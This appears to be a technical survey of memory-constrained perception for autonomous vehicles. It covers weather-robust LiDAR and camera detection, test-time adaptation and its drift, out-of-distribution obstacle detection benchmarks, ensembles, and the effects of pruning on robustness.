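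Two fixed networks guide the training, but the vehicle doesn't need them. One is a detector trained only in normal weather, which penalises repaired features if it can't find the objects in them. The other is a classifier that distinguishes normal from bad weather and penalises features that still look like bad weather. To check that the gain didn't come simply from a bigger network, Li, Geng and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with another kind of generative network of the same size. In unseen weather, that version scored 65.7, compared with 66.0 for the detector with no repair and 72.7 with the diffusion model.

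The repair added 103 mebibytes to peak memory and raised processing time from 29.5 to 70.9 milliseconds per frame. A LiDAR that completes ten scans a second leaves 100 milliseconds for each, so the repair would be fast enough on the researchers' graphics card but might not be on a slower computer in a car.

Li, Geng and colleagues also tried skipping the repair in good weather, with the weather classifier deciding for each frame. The average time fell to 59.6 milliseconds, but the gain in unseen weather shrank from 6.7 to 4.9 points. Peak memory rose to 710 mebibytes, 239 more than without any repair, presumably because the classifier and its intermediate results also take up memory. This makes skipping a poor choice for a vehicle short of memory, because its computer must have room for the peak. The slowest case doesn't get faster either, since in a long snowstorm the classifier would skip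 the repair on hardly any frames.

The method works least well when weather has degraded the LiDAR data most. After training on light simulated weather, the version with the classifier scored 32.8 in heavy simulated snow, slightly below the 34.2 of the existing detector L4DR. Li, Geng and colleagues suggest that such data retain too little of the scene's structure to repair.

### Cleaning the data before detection

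The simplest fix is a snow filter such as DSOR, which has no trained weights to store but must find the neighbours of every point in every scan. Its benefit is uncertain, since deleting snow points improved detection on WADS-3D but barely changed it on CADC. A filter also can't recover echoes that never reached the scanner.

Generative networks try to fill in what is missing. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, built a system called DiffFusion that restores the camera image first and then uses it to restore the LiDAR data:

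1. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in 10 steps, with the foggy or rainy image as an additional input at each step. The result is an estimate of the clear image.
2. A detector finds objects in the restored image and draws boxes around them.
3. The software converts the LiDAR scan into a picture in which each pixel holds a distance, and cuts out the regions inside the boxes.
4. Another network fills in extra pixels between the measured ones, with more for objects that have few points. The original points remain.
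5. A fusion module merges the two sensors and corrects small misalignments between their grids. It learns this from grids shifted at random during training.

The diffusion model runs the same weights ten times, so the number of steps affects time more than memory, although He and colleagues don't report memory use. On a desktop graphics card, DiffFusion processed 4.3 frames per second, compared with 6.2 for its base detector, Focals Conv. DiffFusion therefore took about 230 milliseconds per frame, in which time a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels more than 3 metres.

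They trained the detectors on KITTI and tested them on cars in KITTI-C's simulated weather. They then tested them, without further training, on 442 frames of real fog from DENSE, the dataset by Bijelic and colleagues. These are average precision scores at moderate difficulty:

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Simulated rain | Simulated fog | Simulated sunlight | Real fog (DENSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
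| Focals Conv | Camera, LiDAR | 85.9 | 41.3 | 44.6 | 81.0 | 4.3 |
| DiffFusion | Camera, LiDAR | 85.1 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 82.3 | 31.9 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 81.6 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 78.3 | 30.5 |
| PV-RCNN | LiDAR | 84.4 | 51.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 13.8 |

DiffFusion greatly improved on its base detector in rain and fog, and almost all of the gain came from restoration. In simulated fog, restoration alone raised the score to 69.9, and the new fusion module added 3.5 points. The comparison somewhat favours DiffFusion because its diffusion model was trained on weather-damaged driving images, while the other detectors were trained only on clean data.

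In He et al.'s simulated fog test, SECOND and PV-RCNN both scored higher than DiffFusion using LiDAR alone, which contradicts the paper's claim that DiffFusion leads in all of the simulated conditions. Restoring the image and completing the point cloud mainly undid the harm that foggy camera images did to Focals Conv in that test.

On DENSE, DiffFusion led SECOND by 1.4 points, a small margin for a test of 442 frames. PV-RCNN, the best detector in simulated fog, scored less than half as much as SECOND in real fog. He et al. attribute the general drop in scores to the difference between simulated and real fog, but the roads and sensors also changed. They didn't test the detectors on clear frames from DENSE, so it's impossible to tell from the fog scores how much of the loss was due to fog.

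Filling in points can also reinforce the image detector's errors. If the detector mistakes a patch of fog for a car, the software may add LiDAR points there, and the fusion network then receives matching but false evidence from both sensors. Average precision doesn't measure this risk separately, but counting the false detections inside restored regions would show how often this happens.

### Adapting the network on the road

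Test-time adaptation changes the network instead of the data. Most methods work on batch normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a steady range. For each channel, such a layer computes

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, γ and β are learned weights, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An ordinary network uses the μ and σ² it stored during training. Fog lowers contrast and shifts these statistics, so the stored values no longer fit.

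The cheapest adaptation replaces the stored μ and σ² with values computed from the current images. Tent, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, also adjusts γ and β. There are no labels on the road, so Tent minimises the entropy of the network's own predictions:

H = −Σ_c p_c · ln p_c,

where p_c is the probability of class c. A pixel with probabilities of 0.6 for road and 0.4 for pavement has an entropy of 0.67, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33. Tent therefore pushes the network towards confident answers, on the assumption that confident answers are usually right.

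To adjust a weight, the software has to calculate how the entropy would change with it, working backwards through the network (backpropagation). Song, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *EcoTTA*, explain why this takes so much memory. If a layer computes f_out = f_in · W + b, then the gradients of the loss L are

∂L/∂W = f_inᵀ · ∂L/∂f_out and ∂L/∂f_in = ∂L/∂f_out · Wᵀ.

The gradient for a layer's weights W depends on the layer's input f_in, so the software must keep f_in in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer. Ordinary inference can discard f_in almost immediately. If a layer of this kind is frozen, it only has to pass the gradient back, which requires W but not f_in.

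Updating very few weights does not keep memory use low if those weights are spread through the whole network. The γ and β values of ResNet-50 make up about 0.2 percent of its weights, but updating them with Tent raised memory use from 91 to 1,486 megabytes in Song, Lee and colleagues' image classification tests. CoTTA, which updates every weight, used 3,132 megabytes.

EcoTTA freezes the original network and attaches four or five small trainable blocks to it, each with one normalization layer and one convolutional block. The software keeps intermediate results only for those blocks, which brought total memory for ResNet-50 down to 438 megabytes with four blocks. The blocks must be trained briefly on the original data before the network goes into the car.

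*MECTA*, by Hong, Lyu and colleagues, keeps the adaptation inside the normalization layers but stores less for the backward pass. Its replacement layer stores data for fewer images per batch, fewer channels and fewer layers. The paper's slides report that it cut the running memory of ResNet-50 to 15 percent, but they compare batches of 16 images with batches of 64. The smaller batch alone would cut the stored activations to 25 percent, so most of the saving comes from batch size rather than from the reductions in channels and layers.

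### The risk of drift

Entropy falls when the network becomes more confident, whether or not it is right. A network that adapts to its own mistakes can therefore make them more firmly the next time, and it can also forget how to handle clear weather. Song, Lee and colleagues tested this with DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes images, adding simulated brightness changes, fog, frost and snow one after another and repeating the sequence ten times. The table shows the mIoU averaged over the four conditions:

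| Method | Memory (MB) | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 7 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 280 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| New μ and σ² only | 280 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Tent | 2,721 | 54.6 | 49.6 | 37.4 | 29.9 |
| EcoTTA | 918 | 55.2 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.4 |

Tent had lost all its benefit by the seventh round, and by the tenth it did worse than no adaptation. With Cityscapes' 500 validation images, ten rounds come to 20,000 images, which a camera at 30 frames per second records in 11 minutes. Successive frames of a real drive look much more alike than these images, so the drift could be faster or slower on the road.

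EcoTTA limits drift by penalizing the difference between the output of each added block and that of the frozen network beside it. It also ignores predictions whose entropy is too high. When Song, Lee and colleagues tested it on small images, the error rose over many rounds without the penalty but stayed level with it. *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025) instead returns to earlier versions of the network when the current one can't handle new conditions. Each full copy of a network the size of ResNet-50 takes about 100 megabytes in FP32, although slower storage could hold the copies until the software needs them.

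Using new statistics may be the most useful method in the table for a vehicle short of memory. It gained about 16 points, compared with EcoTTA's 18, without a backward pass, so it doesn't have to store intermediate results for one. However, the memory column seems to leave out the feature maps that any network needs while it runs, since ResNet-50's 91 megabytes without adaptation is about the size of its weights. The column therefore doesn't show peak memory in the usual sense.

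New statistics need enough data to be reliable, which is a problem when images arrive one at a time. In Song, Lee and colleagues' tests on small images, using only new statistics gave an error rate of 41 percent with batches of 16 and 99 percent with single images, compared with 70 percent without adaptation. Blending the new statistics with the stored ones cut the single-image error to 54 percent. The problem is smaller for segmentation because one street scene supplies many positions to average over, and the Cityscapes test worked with batches of two.

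Using any of this in a car presents two practical problems. Software for embedded computers often merges normalization layers into the neighbouring convolutions to save time, which leaves no separate μ, σ², γ and β to adapt. A network that keeps changing is also no longer the one engineers tested before release. Resetting it to the released version at the start of each drive would limit this second problem, but Tent's results suggest that it can drift seriously within a single drive.

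The table below compares each method with its own baseline. The rows use different scores, datasets and kinds of damage, so the sizes of the gains don't show which method is best.

| Method | Gain over its baseline | Added memory | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cameras added to LiDAR (Kumar and colleagues) | 3.8 mAP with intact LiDAR, 16.0 with 90% of points deleted | Not reported | nuScenes, simulated damage |
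| Separated and reweighted features (Ding and colleagues) | 5.0 mAP in heavy fog, 11.5 with one LiDAR beam | Not reported; 22% more computation | nuScenes, simulated damage |
| Radar-guided repair (Li, Geng and colleagues) | 6.7 AP in unseen weather | 103 MiB; 41 ms per frame | K-Radar, real weather |
| Radar-guided repair, skipped in good weather | 4.9 AP in unseen weather | 239 MiB; 30 ms per frame on average | K-Radar, real weather |
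| Diffusion restoration and new fusion (He and colleagues) | 19.0 AP in rain, 28.8 in fog | Not reported; 6.2 to 4.3 frames per second | KITTI-C, simulated weather |
| The same restoration system | 27.6 AP | Not reported | DENSE, real fog |
| New normalization statistics | 16 mIoU | None by the paper's count | Cityscapes, simulated weather |
| Tent | 17 mIoU in round 1, a loss of 7 in round 10 | 2,441 MB | Cityscapes, simulated weather |
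| EcoTTA | 18 mIoU | 638 MB | Cityscapes, simulated weather |

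## Rare objects and unfamiliar scenes

Rare and unfamiliar objects can cause errors even on clear images. Cityscapes, for example, has a class for trains but contains very few of them. *OoDIS* (2024) gives the examples of a deer and a cardboard box in the road, which belong to none of the network's classes. A car lying on its roof belongs to a very common class but looks unlike the cars the network has learned to recognise.

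Engineers can collect more pictures of trains or give those pictures more weight in training. They can't list everything that might fall off a trailer, so they usually aim to have the network flag unknown objects as unfamiliar without naming them. The network may still recognise the overturned car, flag it as unfamiliar, or misclassify it with high confidence.

### The benchmarks

Most benchmarks count an object as unknown if it falls outside the 19 classes scored in Cityscapes. The best known is *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021). Its anomaly track has 100 pictures from the internet with strange objects anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track has 327 test images of 31 different objects placed on roads, with some images taken at night or in snow. Only the road area counts towards the obstacle track's score.

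The obstacle track was also meant to cover known classes in unexpected places, but *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that all the track's obstacles fall outside the Cityscapes classes. A network's score on the track therefore doesn't measure whether it would recognise an overturned car.

Fishyscapes has two sets of images: Cityscapes images with pasted-in objects, and real photographs with small obstacles from the older Lost and Found dataset. *CODA* (2022) tests object detection instead of segmentation. It has 1,500 real scenes with about four unusual objects each, from more than 30 categories. Standard detectors reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8 percent on it. That result is four years old, so current detectors may do better.

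Two newer datasets are harder. ISSU (Laskar et al., 2025) includes its own training images as well as tests for networks trained on Cityscapes. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi et al., 2026) contains recordings of unknown objects from a LiDAR and six cameras, made in clear and cloudy weather, at night, in rain and in snow.

### Scores and false alarms

In these segmentation tests, the network gives every pixel or laser point an anomaly score. AP then measures how well the scores rank unknown pixels above known ones. The other usual measure, FPR95, is the false-alarm rate at a high detection rate. Researchers lower the alarm threshold until the network flags 95 percent of the unknown pixels, and then compute

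FPR95 = (known pixels flagged) / (all known pixels).

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with the strongest earlier ones. The table combines its results with those of Yan and colleagues. All values are percentages, and the ISSU rows are for networks trained on Cityscapes.

| Test set | Method | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, obstacles | SAFe | 95.5 | 0.04 |
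| *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, anomalies | UNO | 96.3 | 2.0 |
| Fishyscapes, real obstacles (validation images) | UNO with SAFe's post-processing | 89.1 | 1.1 |
| ISSU, obstacles (temporal subset) | SAFe | 85.8 | 4.8 |
| ISSU, anomalies (temporal subset) | UNO | 37.2 | 92.4 |
| ISSU, anomalies (temporal subset) | SAFe | 28.7 | 20.4 |
| DriveOSS, LiDAR | LIDO | 4.4 | 32.7 |

Only the older benchmarks look almost solved. On ISSU's anomalies, UNO has a higher AP than SAFe because it ranks some unknown pixels clearly above the rest. But it has to flag nearly the whole image to catch 95 percent of all unknown pixels. SAFe's false-alarm rate of 20.4 percent is much better but would still mean more than 400,000 wrongly flagged pixels in a 1024 by 2048 image. Training SAFe on ISSU's own images raised its AP to 54.2 but barely changed the false-alarm rate.

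LIDO, which scores the features of LiDAR points, has the lowest false-alarm rate on DriveOSS. The test frames contain about 308 unknown points on average. To find 290 unknown points in a scan with 100,000 known points, LIDO would wrongly flag about 33,000 known points. Flagged points also lose their ordinary class. With an alarm threshold chosen on validation data to catch 95 percent of unknown points, LIDO's mIoU for the known classes fell from 41.0 to 23.0. These results pool all weather conditions, and the test set has only two drives each for night, rain and snow, so even separate results would be weak evidence about any one of these conditions.

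Restricting the test to the road also leaves out many false alarms. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, tested a detector on Lost and Found, both on the road area alone and on the full image. It had an AP of 87.5 percent and an FPR95 of 1.8 percent on the road area, but an AP of 0.2 percent and an FPR95 of 70.5 percent on the full image. Some of the alarms counted as false off the road may be for unfamiliar objects, since only the labelled obstacles count as unknown. A vehicle could ignore alarms outside the road, but it would then depend on another network to find the road correctly.

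### Scores from the network's own outputs

The cheapest way to detect unknown objects is to compute an anomaly score from the outputs of the segmentation network already in the car. Before a network produces probabilities, it computes a raw score z_c, called a logit, for each class c. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

Common anomaly scores are 1 minus the largest probability, the entropy of the probabilities, and the largest logit with its sign reversed. The largest logit holds information that is lost when logits are converted to probabilities. In a network with two classes, logits of 12 and 9 give a probability of 0.95 for the first class, and so do logits of 3 and 0. The low logits in the second case may mean that the object resembles neither class.

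In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) computed several scores from one network. On Lost and Found, the largest logit reached an AP of 60.2, while entropy reached 36.9. On the obstacle track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, both reached 42.7.

These scores need no extra weights, and in tests by Yan and colleagues they added at most 0.25 milliseconds per frame. But they don't work reliably across network designs. In the LiDAR tests, the largest-probability score ranked unknown points above known ones 79 percent of the time with one network and 26 percent with another, where guessing would give 50 percent. Adding cameras did not consistently improve the results.

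### Training with pasted-in objects

A network can also learn to be unsure about unfamiliar things. Researchers cut out objects from an everyday dataset such as COCO, leaving out the classes the network already knows, and paste them into street scenes. In the method Maximized Entropy, ordinary pixels keep the usual loss, −log p_y for the true class y. Pasted pixels get

L = −(1/K) · Σ_c log p_c,

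where K is the number of classes. This loss is smallest when every class has the same probability, so the network learns to give no clear answer for these pixels.

In Shoeb and colleagues' tests, this training raised the AP of the entropy score from 42.7 to 81.5 on the obstacle track and cut the false-alarm rate from 4.3 to 1.0 percent. It uses no extra memory in the car, but it lowered the network's mIoU on the known Cityscapes classes by about 2 points. A separate module for unknown objects avoids this loss but takes up memory.

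It is unclear how far the gain extends to objects unlike the pasted ones. Fishyscapes' artificial set can't answer this, because its unknown objects are also pasted in, so a network may have learned to spot the traces of pasting. The obstacle track is better evidence, since its objects were physically on the road, but it has only 31 of them.

### Pixels that no mask claims

Several of the best methods, including UNO, use Mask2Former, a segmentation network that doesn't classify each pixel separately. It predicts a set of masks, each with its own class probabilities. For a pixel, the score of class k is

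q_k = Σ_i p_i(k) · m_i,

where m_i, between 0 and 1, is how strongly mask i covers the pixel and p_i(k) is the probability that the mask shows class k. The method RbA, short for "rejected by all", then computes the anomaly score

RbA = −Σ_k tanh(q_k).

If one mask covers a pixel with a strength of 0.9 and has a probability of 0.95 for road, q_road is 0.855 and the anomaly score is about −0.69, ignoring the other classes. If no mask of a known class covers a pixel on a cardboard box, all its q_k are near zero, so its score is also near zero. This is higher than −0.69, so the pixel is rated more anomalous.

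On the obstacle track, RbA had an AP of 87.9 when trained without pasted-in objects and 95.1 when trained with them. However, Shoeb and colleagues note that RbA and UNO use a large backbone, with about 200 million weights that take up 400 megabytes in 16-bit numbers, and they consider these methods impractical for real-time use in a vehicle.

### Pre-trained features and language

Other methods learn what normal street scenes look like from the features of a large pre-trained image encoder. PixOOD, the detector that de Martino and colleagues tested, divides the image into small patches and compares the features of each with 1,000 stored examples per class. A patch unlike every class gets a high anomaly score. The original encoder has about 300 million weights, but de Martino and colleagues matched the published accuracy on the road area with one of about 21 million. They didn't test the large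 encoder on full images, where it may raise fewer false alarms than the small one.

The small version processed 75 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Orin with images 640 pixels wide. The AP of 87.5 comes from images 2,048 pixels wide, on which small obstacles cover many more pixels, so the two figures don't describe the same system.

Vision-language models such as CLIP give an image and a matching phrase similar vectors, so they can compare images with words. If v is the vector of an image region and t_c that of the name of class c, a simple anomaly score is

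s = 1 − max_c cos(v, t_c),

which is high when the region matches none of the known names. Engineers can compute the text vectors in advance, so the vehicle needs only the image encoder.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also supplies phrases that name possible unknown objects, which raised its AP on Fishyscapes' real obstacles to 75.0. These phrases can help with hazards someone has thought of, but objects named in advance are no longer really unknown. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) needs a mask-based network to start from, and improved that network's AP on the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* anomaly track by 6.4 points.

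SAFe uses words to reduce false alarms. It first estimates how probable each feature vector z is in normal street scenes:

p(z) = Σ_y p(z | y) · P(y),

where y runs over the known classes. A low p(z) gives a high anomaly score. SAM3, a large segmentation model that accepts text prompts, then divides the image into segments, and SAFe averages the scores within each. Finally, SAM3 finds everything that matches "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky", and SAFe sets the anomaly score there to the minimum.

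On Fishyscapes' real obstacles, these SAM3 steps raised SAFe's AP from 60.4 to 81.3 but also raised its false-alarm rate from 2.5 to 11.0 percent. They also make SAFe far too slow for driving. It needs 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 107 metres. The part that estimates p(z) has 258 million weights, and the vehicle would also have to hold SAM3 and two image encoders in memory.

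### Ensembles and their memory cost

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree on familiar images because they learned the same answers from the training data. Their answers for an unfamiliar object depend more on chance differences between them, so disagreement suggests that they lack relevant training data.

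The entropy H of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

H(mean prediction) = mean of the networks' own entropies + disagreement.

Suppose one network gives a pixel a probability of 0.95 for car and 0.05 for road, and another gives the reverse. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 0.69. Each network's entropy is 0.20, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.49. If both networks had predicted 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy of the average would again be 0.69, but the disagreement would be zero. This second case happens with ambiguous pixels, such as those on the edge of a car.

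Every network in an ordinary ensemble has its own weights, so five networks need five times the weight memory. If they run one after another, they can reuse the same space for feature maps, so peak memory grows less than fivefold, but processing takes about five times as long.

The simplest saving is to share the backbone and train only several small heads, which *probly* (2026) does with ten. *BatchEnsemble* (2020) shares almost all the weights in every layer. As *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) sets out, the weights of network i are

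W_i = W ⊙ (r_i · s_iᵀ),

where W is the shared weight matrix, r_i and s_i are two short vectors that belong to network i, and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate networks need 5 million weights. With shared weights they need 1 million plus 5 × 2,000, or 1.01 million. The software still has to compute feature maps for each of the five.

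Sharing weights between the members of an ensemble may remove the disagreement that makes the ensemble useful. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested BatchEnsemble on small images and found that it detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as a single network, and less well than a full ensemble.

In *Robust and Efficient Machine Learning Algorithms for Visual Recognition*, Cygert (2021) tried another form of sharing, called MIMO, with the object detector Faster R-CNN. During training, the network receives two street images at once and learns to output a separate set of boxes for each. After training, it receives the same image twice, and the software merges the two sets of boxes. Cygert trained on Cityscapes and tested on clean and artificially corrupted images. The weight memory below is calculated for 32-bit numbers.

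| Detector | Weight memory | Time per image | Clean mAP | Corrupted mAP | Calibration error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 166 MB | 88 ms | 0.386 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| One MIMO network | 166 MB | 102 ms | 0.409 | 0.172 | 0.075 |
| Ensemble of two | 331 MB | 176 ms | 0.406 | 0.116 | 0.124 |
| Ensemble of five | 828 MB | – | 0.417 | 0.122 | 0.129 |

The MIMO network did better on corrupted images than five separate networks while using a fifth of their weight memory. Disagreement between its outputs explains little of this advantage. With only one of its two outputs, the network scored 0.405 on clean images, so most of the gain on those images came from the unusual training. Its advantage over ensembles was much smaller on real night images from BDD100K. After training on daytime images, it scored 0.244 on them, compared with 0.240 for an ensemble of two and 0.233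 for a single network.

Ordinary ensembles helped with unfamiliar cities. Cygert trained five segmentation networks on Cityscapes, with different backbones and augmentation, and tested them on BDD100K. Together they reached an mIoU of 56.2, compared with 52.6 for the best single network, and their confidence was better calibrated. Cygert then used the ensemble to label BDD100K images and trained one network on those labels, which raised that network's mIoU from 49.1 to 54.2. Training the network on its own labels raised it only to 51.4. An ensemble can therefore label training images on a server, and the car only has to hold one network in memory.

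Ensembles have a poor record at detecting unknown objects. On the obstacle track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Shoeb and colleagues list an ordinary ensemble with an AP of 1.1 and a false-alarm rate of 77 percent, compared with 15.7 and 17 percent for the largest-probability score. The ensemble's score was the total entropy, which also rises for ambiguous pixels of known classes, but this can't fully explain the gap because the largest-probability score has the same weakness. Ensembles' better results in image classification therefore don't justify the extra memory they need for finding obstacles on the road.

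### What compression does to rare and unknown objects

Compression can harm detection of rare classes more than the overall score suggests. When Cygert pruned a detector by removing whole filters, detection of trains, trucks and buses got much worse, while cars were much less affected. Rarity is only part of the reason, since some of these classes are also hard to tell apart or often partly hidden. Still, giving rare classes more weight during training raised the pruned detector's AP for trains from 0.10 to 0.18 at a compression rate of 70 percent. Its mAP rose from 0.324 to 0.343, whereas the unpruned detector's rose by only 0.007. The weighting uses no extra memory in the vehicle. Hooker, Courville and colleagues also found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) that compression affects some classes and images much more than others.

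Nobody appears to have tested whether a pruned or INT8 driving network still flags unknown objects on benchmarks such as these. Shoeb and colleagues list quantization as future work. De Martino and colleagues ran PixOOD in 16-bit numbers but not in INT8. At 16 bits, an optimised routine in the image encoder became numerically unstable on the Jetson AGX Orin and produced outputs almost unrelated to the correct ones, although the same routine worked on a desktop graphics card. Replacing the routine fixed the fault, but the failure shows that a detector has to be tested on the computer that will run it.

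The nearest evidence on INT8 comes from a small separate network that detects unfamiliar inputs. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) reports that the network's 8-bit versions did this slightly less well than the floating-point ones, and that the drop in performance was larger than is usual in image classification. This is plausibly because an anomaly score depends on the outputs' exact values, so a small rounding error can push it across the alarm threshold. Rounding changes a classifier's answer only if it changes which class has the largest output.

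The evidence on pruning comes from image classification, where its effect depends on the method. *Average of Pruning* (2023) improved the detection of unfamiliar images by combining weight averaging with a pruning method that resets the remaining weights to their starting values and retrains them. Fine-tuning the remaining weights instead worked less well, and removing weights at random made detection worse. These networks assign one class to a whole picture, so the results may not carry over to detecting a small box on a road. Researchers could test this by running pruned and INT8 versions of the same segmentation network on the obstacle track and DriveOSS, and comparing false-alarm rates at the same detection rate.

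## What pruning does to robustness

Pruning can remove half or more of the weights from many networks with almost no change in clean accuracy, so it is an obvious way to save memory. Its effect on corruption robustness, such as accuracy in noise, fog or darkness, is less clear. Since 2019, researchers have reported large losses, no effect, and clear gains. They used different tasks, networks and pruning methods, and experiments have tested only some of these differences as possible causes of the conflicting results.

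### How pruning works

Magnitude pruning ranks weights by their absolute value, because a weight close to zero changes a layer's output very little. The basic version has four steps:

1. Train the full network.
2. Rank all its weights by absolute value.
3. Set the smallest ones, for example the lowest 50 percent, to zero.
4. Train the remaining weights a little longer to recover lost accuracy (fine-tuning).

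Gradual magnitude pruning instead removes weights while the network is still training. Cygert and Czyżewski (2021), in *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection*, use a common schedule for this:

s_t = s_f + (s_i − s_f) · (1 − (t − t₀) / (n·Δt))³,

where s_t is the share of weights at zero in epoch t (an epoch is one pass through the training data), s_i is the share at the start, usually 0, and s_f is the final share. Pruning begins in epoch t₀ and takes n steps, Δt epochs apart. If the target is 80 percent, the network has already lost 70 percent of its weights halfway through the schedule. The later steps are small, which gives the network time to adjust.

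Filter pruning removes larger units called filters, each a block of weights that produces one channel of a feature map. The software adds up the absolute values of each filter's weights and removes the filters with the lowest sums. It can then also remove the weights in the next layer that process the missing channels. If a layer loses 30 percent of its input channels and 30 percent of its filters, it keeps 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, of its weights. Its output shrinks by 30 percent, so the 67-megabyte feature map calculated at the start of the report would take 47 megabytes.

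A variant called network slimming uses the learned factor γ by which batch normalization multiplies each channel. During training, a penalty proportional to the sum of all |γ| pushes many of these factors towards zero. The method then deletes the channels whose γ is close to zero.

### When zeros save memory

A weight of zero takes up as many bits as any other number. To save memory, the software has to store only the remaining weights, together with their positions. For N weights of b bits each, of which a share s is zero, this takes

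(1 − s) · N · (b + i) bits,

where i is the number of bits per position. The dense network takes N · b bits, so sparse storage only saves memory if s is greater than i / (b + i). With 16-bit weights and 16-bit positions, the break-even point is 50 percent. The positions can instead form a bitmap, which uses one bit for every weight in the original network to mark whether it is still there. ResNet-50's 25 million weights would take up this many megabytes at 16 bits:

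| Weights at zero | Stored densely | With 16-bit positions | With a bitmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 90 | 48 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 28 |
| 90% | 50 | 10 | 8 |

These savings help during inference only if the computer can work directly with the sparse format. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, acknowledge that their calculated savings would require specialised hardware. Removing single weights also leaves every feature map at its full size, so it may barely change peak memory. Filter pruning avoids both problems if the software deletes the filters rather than just setting them to zero.

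### Two opposed predictions

Large networks may have more weights than they need for common images, and the extra weights may help them handle unusual ones. If pruning removed those weights, accuracy on a clean test set would hardly fall, because the set contains few unusual images. Robustness would then decline sooner and further than clean accuracy.

The opposite prediction is that pruning improves robustness until it removes weights that the network needs. On this view, the surplus weights fit accidental details of the clean training images, such as fine texture, which noise and snow destroy. A network that relies less on those details should do better on corrupted images.

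The score on clean data could stay nearly constant under either account, so only tests on other data can distinguish them. Both could also be right, if light pruning improves robustness and heavy pruning reduces it.

### Losses in image classification

Hooker and colleagues tested gradual magnitude pruning on a ResNet-50 network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks from scratch for each level of pruning to separate the effects of pruning from chance differences between training runs. With 90 percent of the weights removed, mean accuracy fell only from 76.7 to 72.6 percent.

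For each class, they then compared recall, the share of its images that the network classified correctly, with the network's overall accuracy. They used a statistical test to check whether the gap between the two had changed. At 90 percent pruning it had changed significantly for 637 of the 1,000 classes. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and concentrated in fewer classes. (Storing the weights as 8-bit integers affected far fewer classes.)

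A significance threshold of 5 percent would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes even if pruning had no effect, so the 68 classes flagged at 30 percent pruning are weak evidence of harm. The 372 flagged at 70 percent and the 637 at 90 percent are far too many to be due to chance.

The pruned networks also did worse on corrupted images. These are some of the accuracy scores, in percent:

| Test images | Unpruned | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
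|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| Changed brightness | 69.5 | 67.5 | 64.1 |
| Fog | 56.2 | 54.5 | 50.4 |
| Defocus blur | 49.8 | 47.5 | 44.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4 | 42.0 | 32.9 |
| Impulse noise | 42.2 | 37.9 | 25.3 |

In tests by Hooker and colleagues, pruning reduced robustness mainly to noise. With 90 percent of its weights removed, the network lost 4.1 percentage points on clean images, between 4 and 6 points on each of the nine listed corruptions that don't involve noise, and 13 to 17 points on the three kinds of noise. Hooker and colleagues express the losses as shares of the unpruned network's score, which makes pruning look harmful under almost every corruption. In fog, for example, the network lost 10 percent of its score, compared with 5 percent on clean images.

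The researchers also looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones. At 90 percent pruning, about a tenth of the test images met this condition. An unpruned network classified only 40 percent of them correctly, compared with 77 percent of all images. In a study with 85 volunteers, 44 percent of the affected images required telling similar classes apart, compared with 9 percent of the others. Visible corruption was about equally common in both groups, at roughly 14 percent. Pruning thus changed the answers mainly on images that were already difficult, which supports the first prediction only in part. The selection method also explains some of this pattern, since a network is most likely to change its answer where its confidence was already low.

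Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, approached the question from the other direction. They measured the largest share of a network that they could remove before its accuracy fell more than half a percentage point below that of the unpruned network. They call this the network's prune potential, and it can differ between clean and corrupted images. The first three networks below classify small images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and the last classifies ImageNet photographs:

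| Network | Weights removable, clean | Weights removable, corrupted | Filter pruning, clean | Filter pruning, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 85% | 67% | 65% | 55% |
| VGG16 | 98% | 81% | 85% | 66% |
| WRN16-8 | 98% | 96% | 86% | 76% |
| ResNet18 | 86% | 64% | 14% | 14% |

Choosing the amount of pruning by clean accuracy alone would therefore prune most of these networks too much. The corrupted columns are averages over many corruptions, so they don't show the worst cases. Under some kinds of noise, ResNet20's prune potential was close to zero, meaning that even light pruning lowered accuracy by more than half a point.

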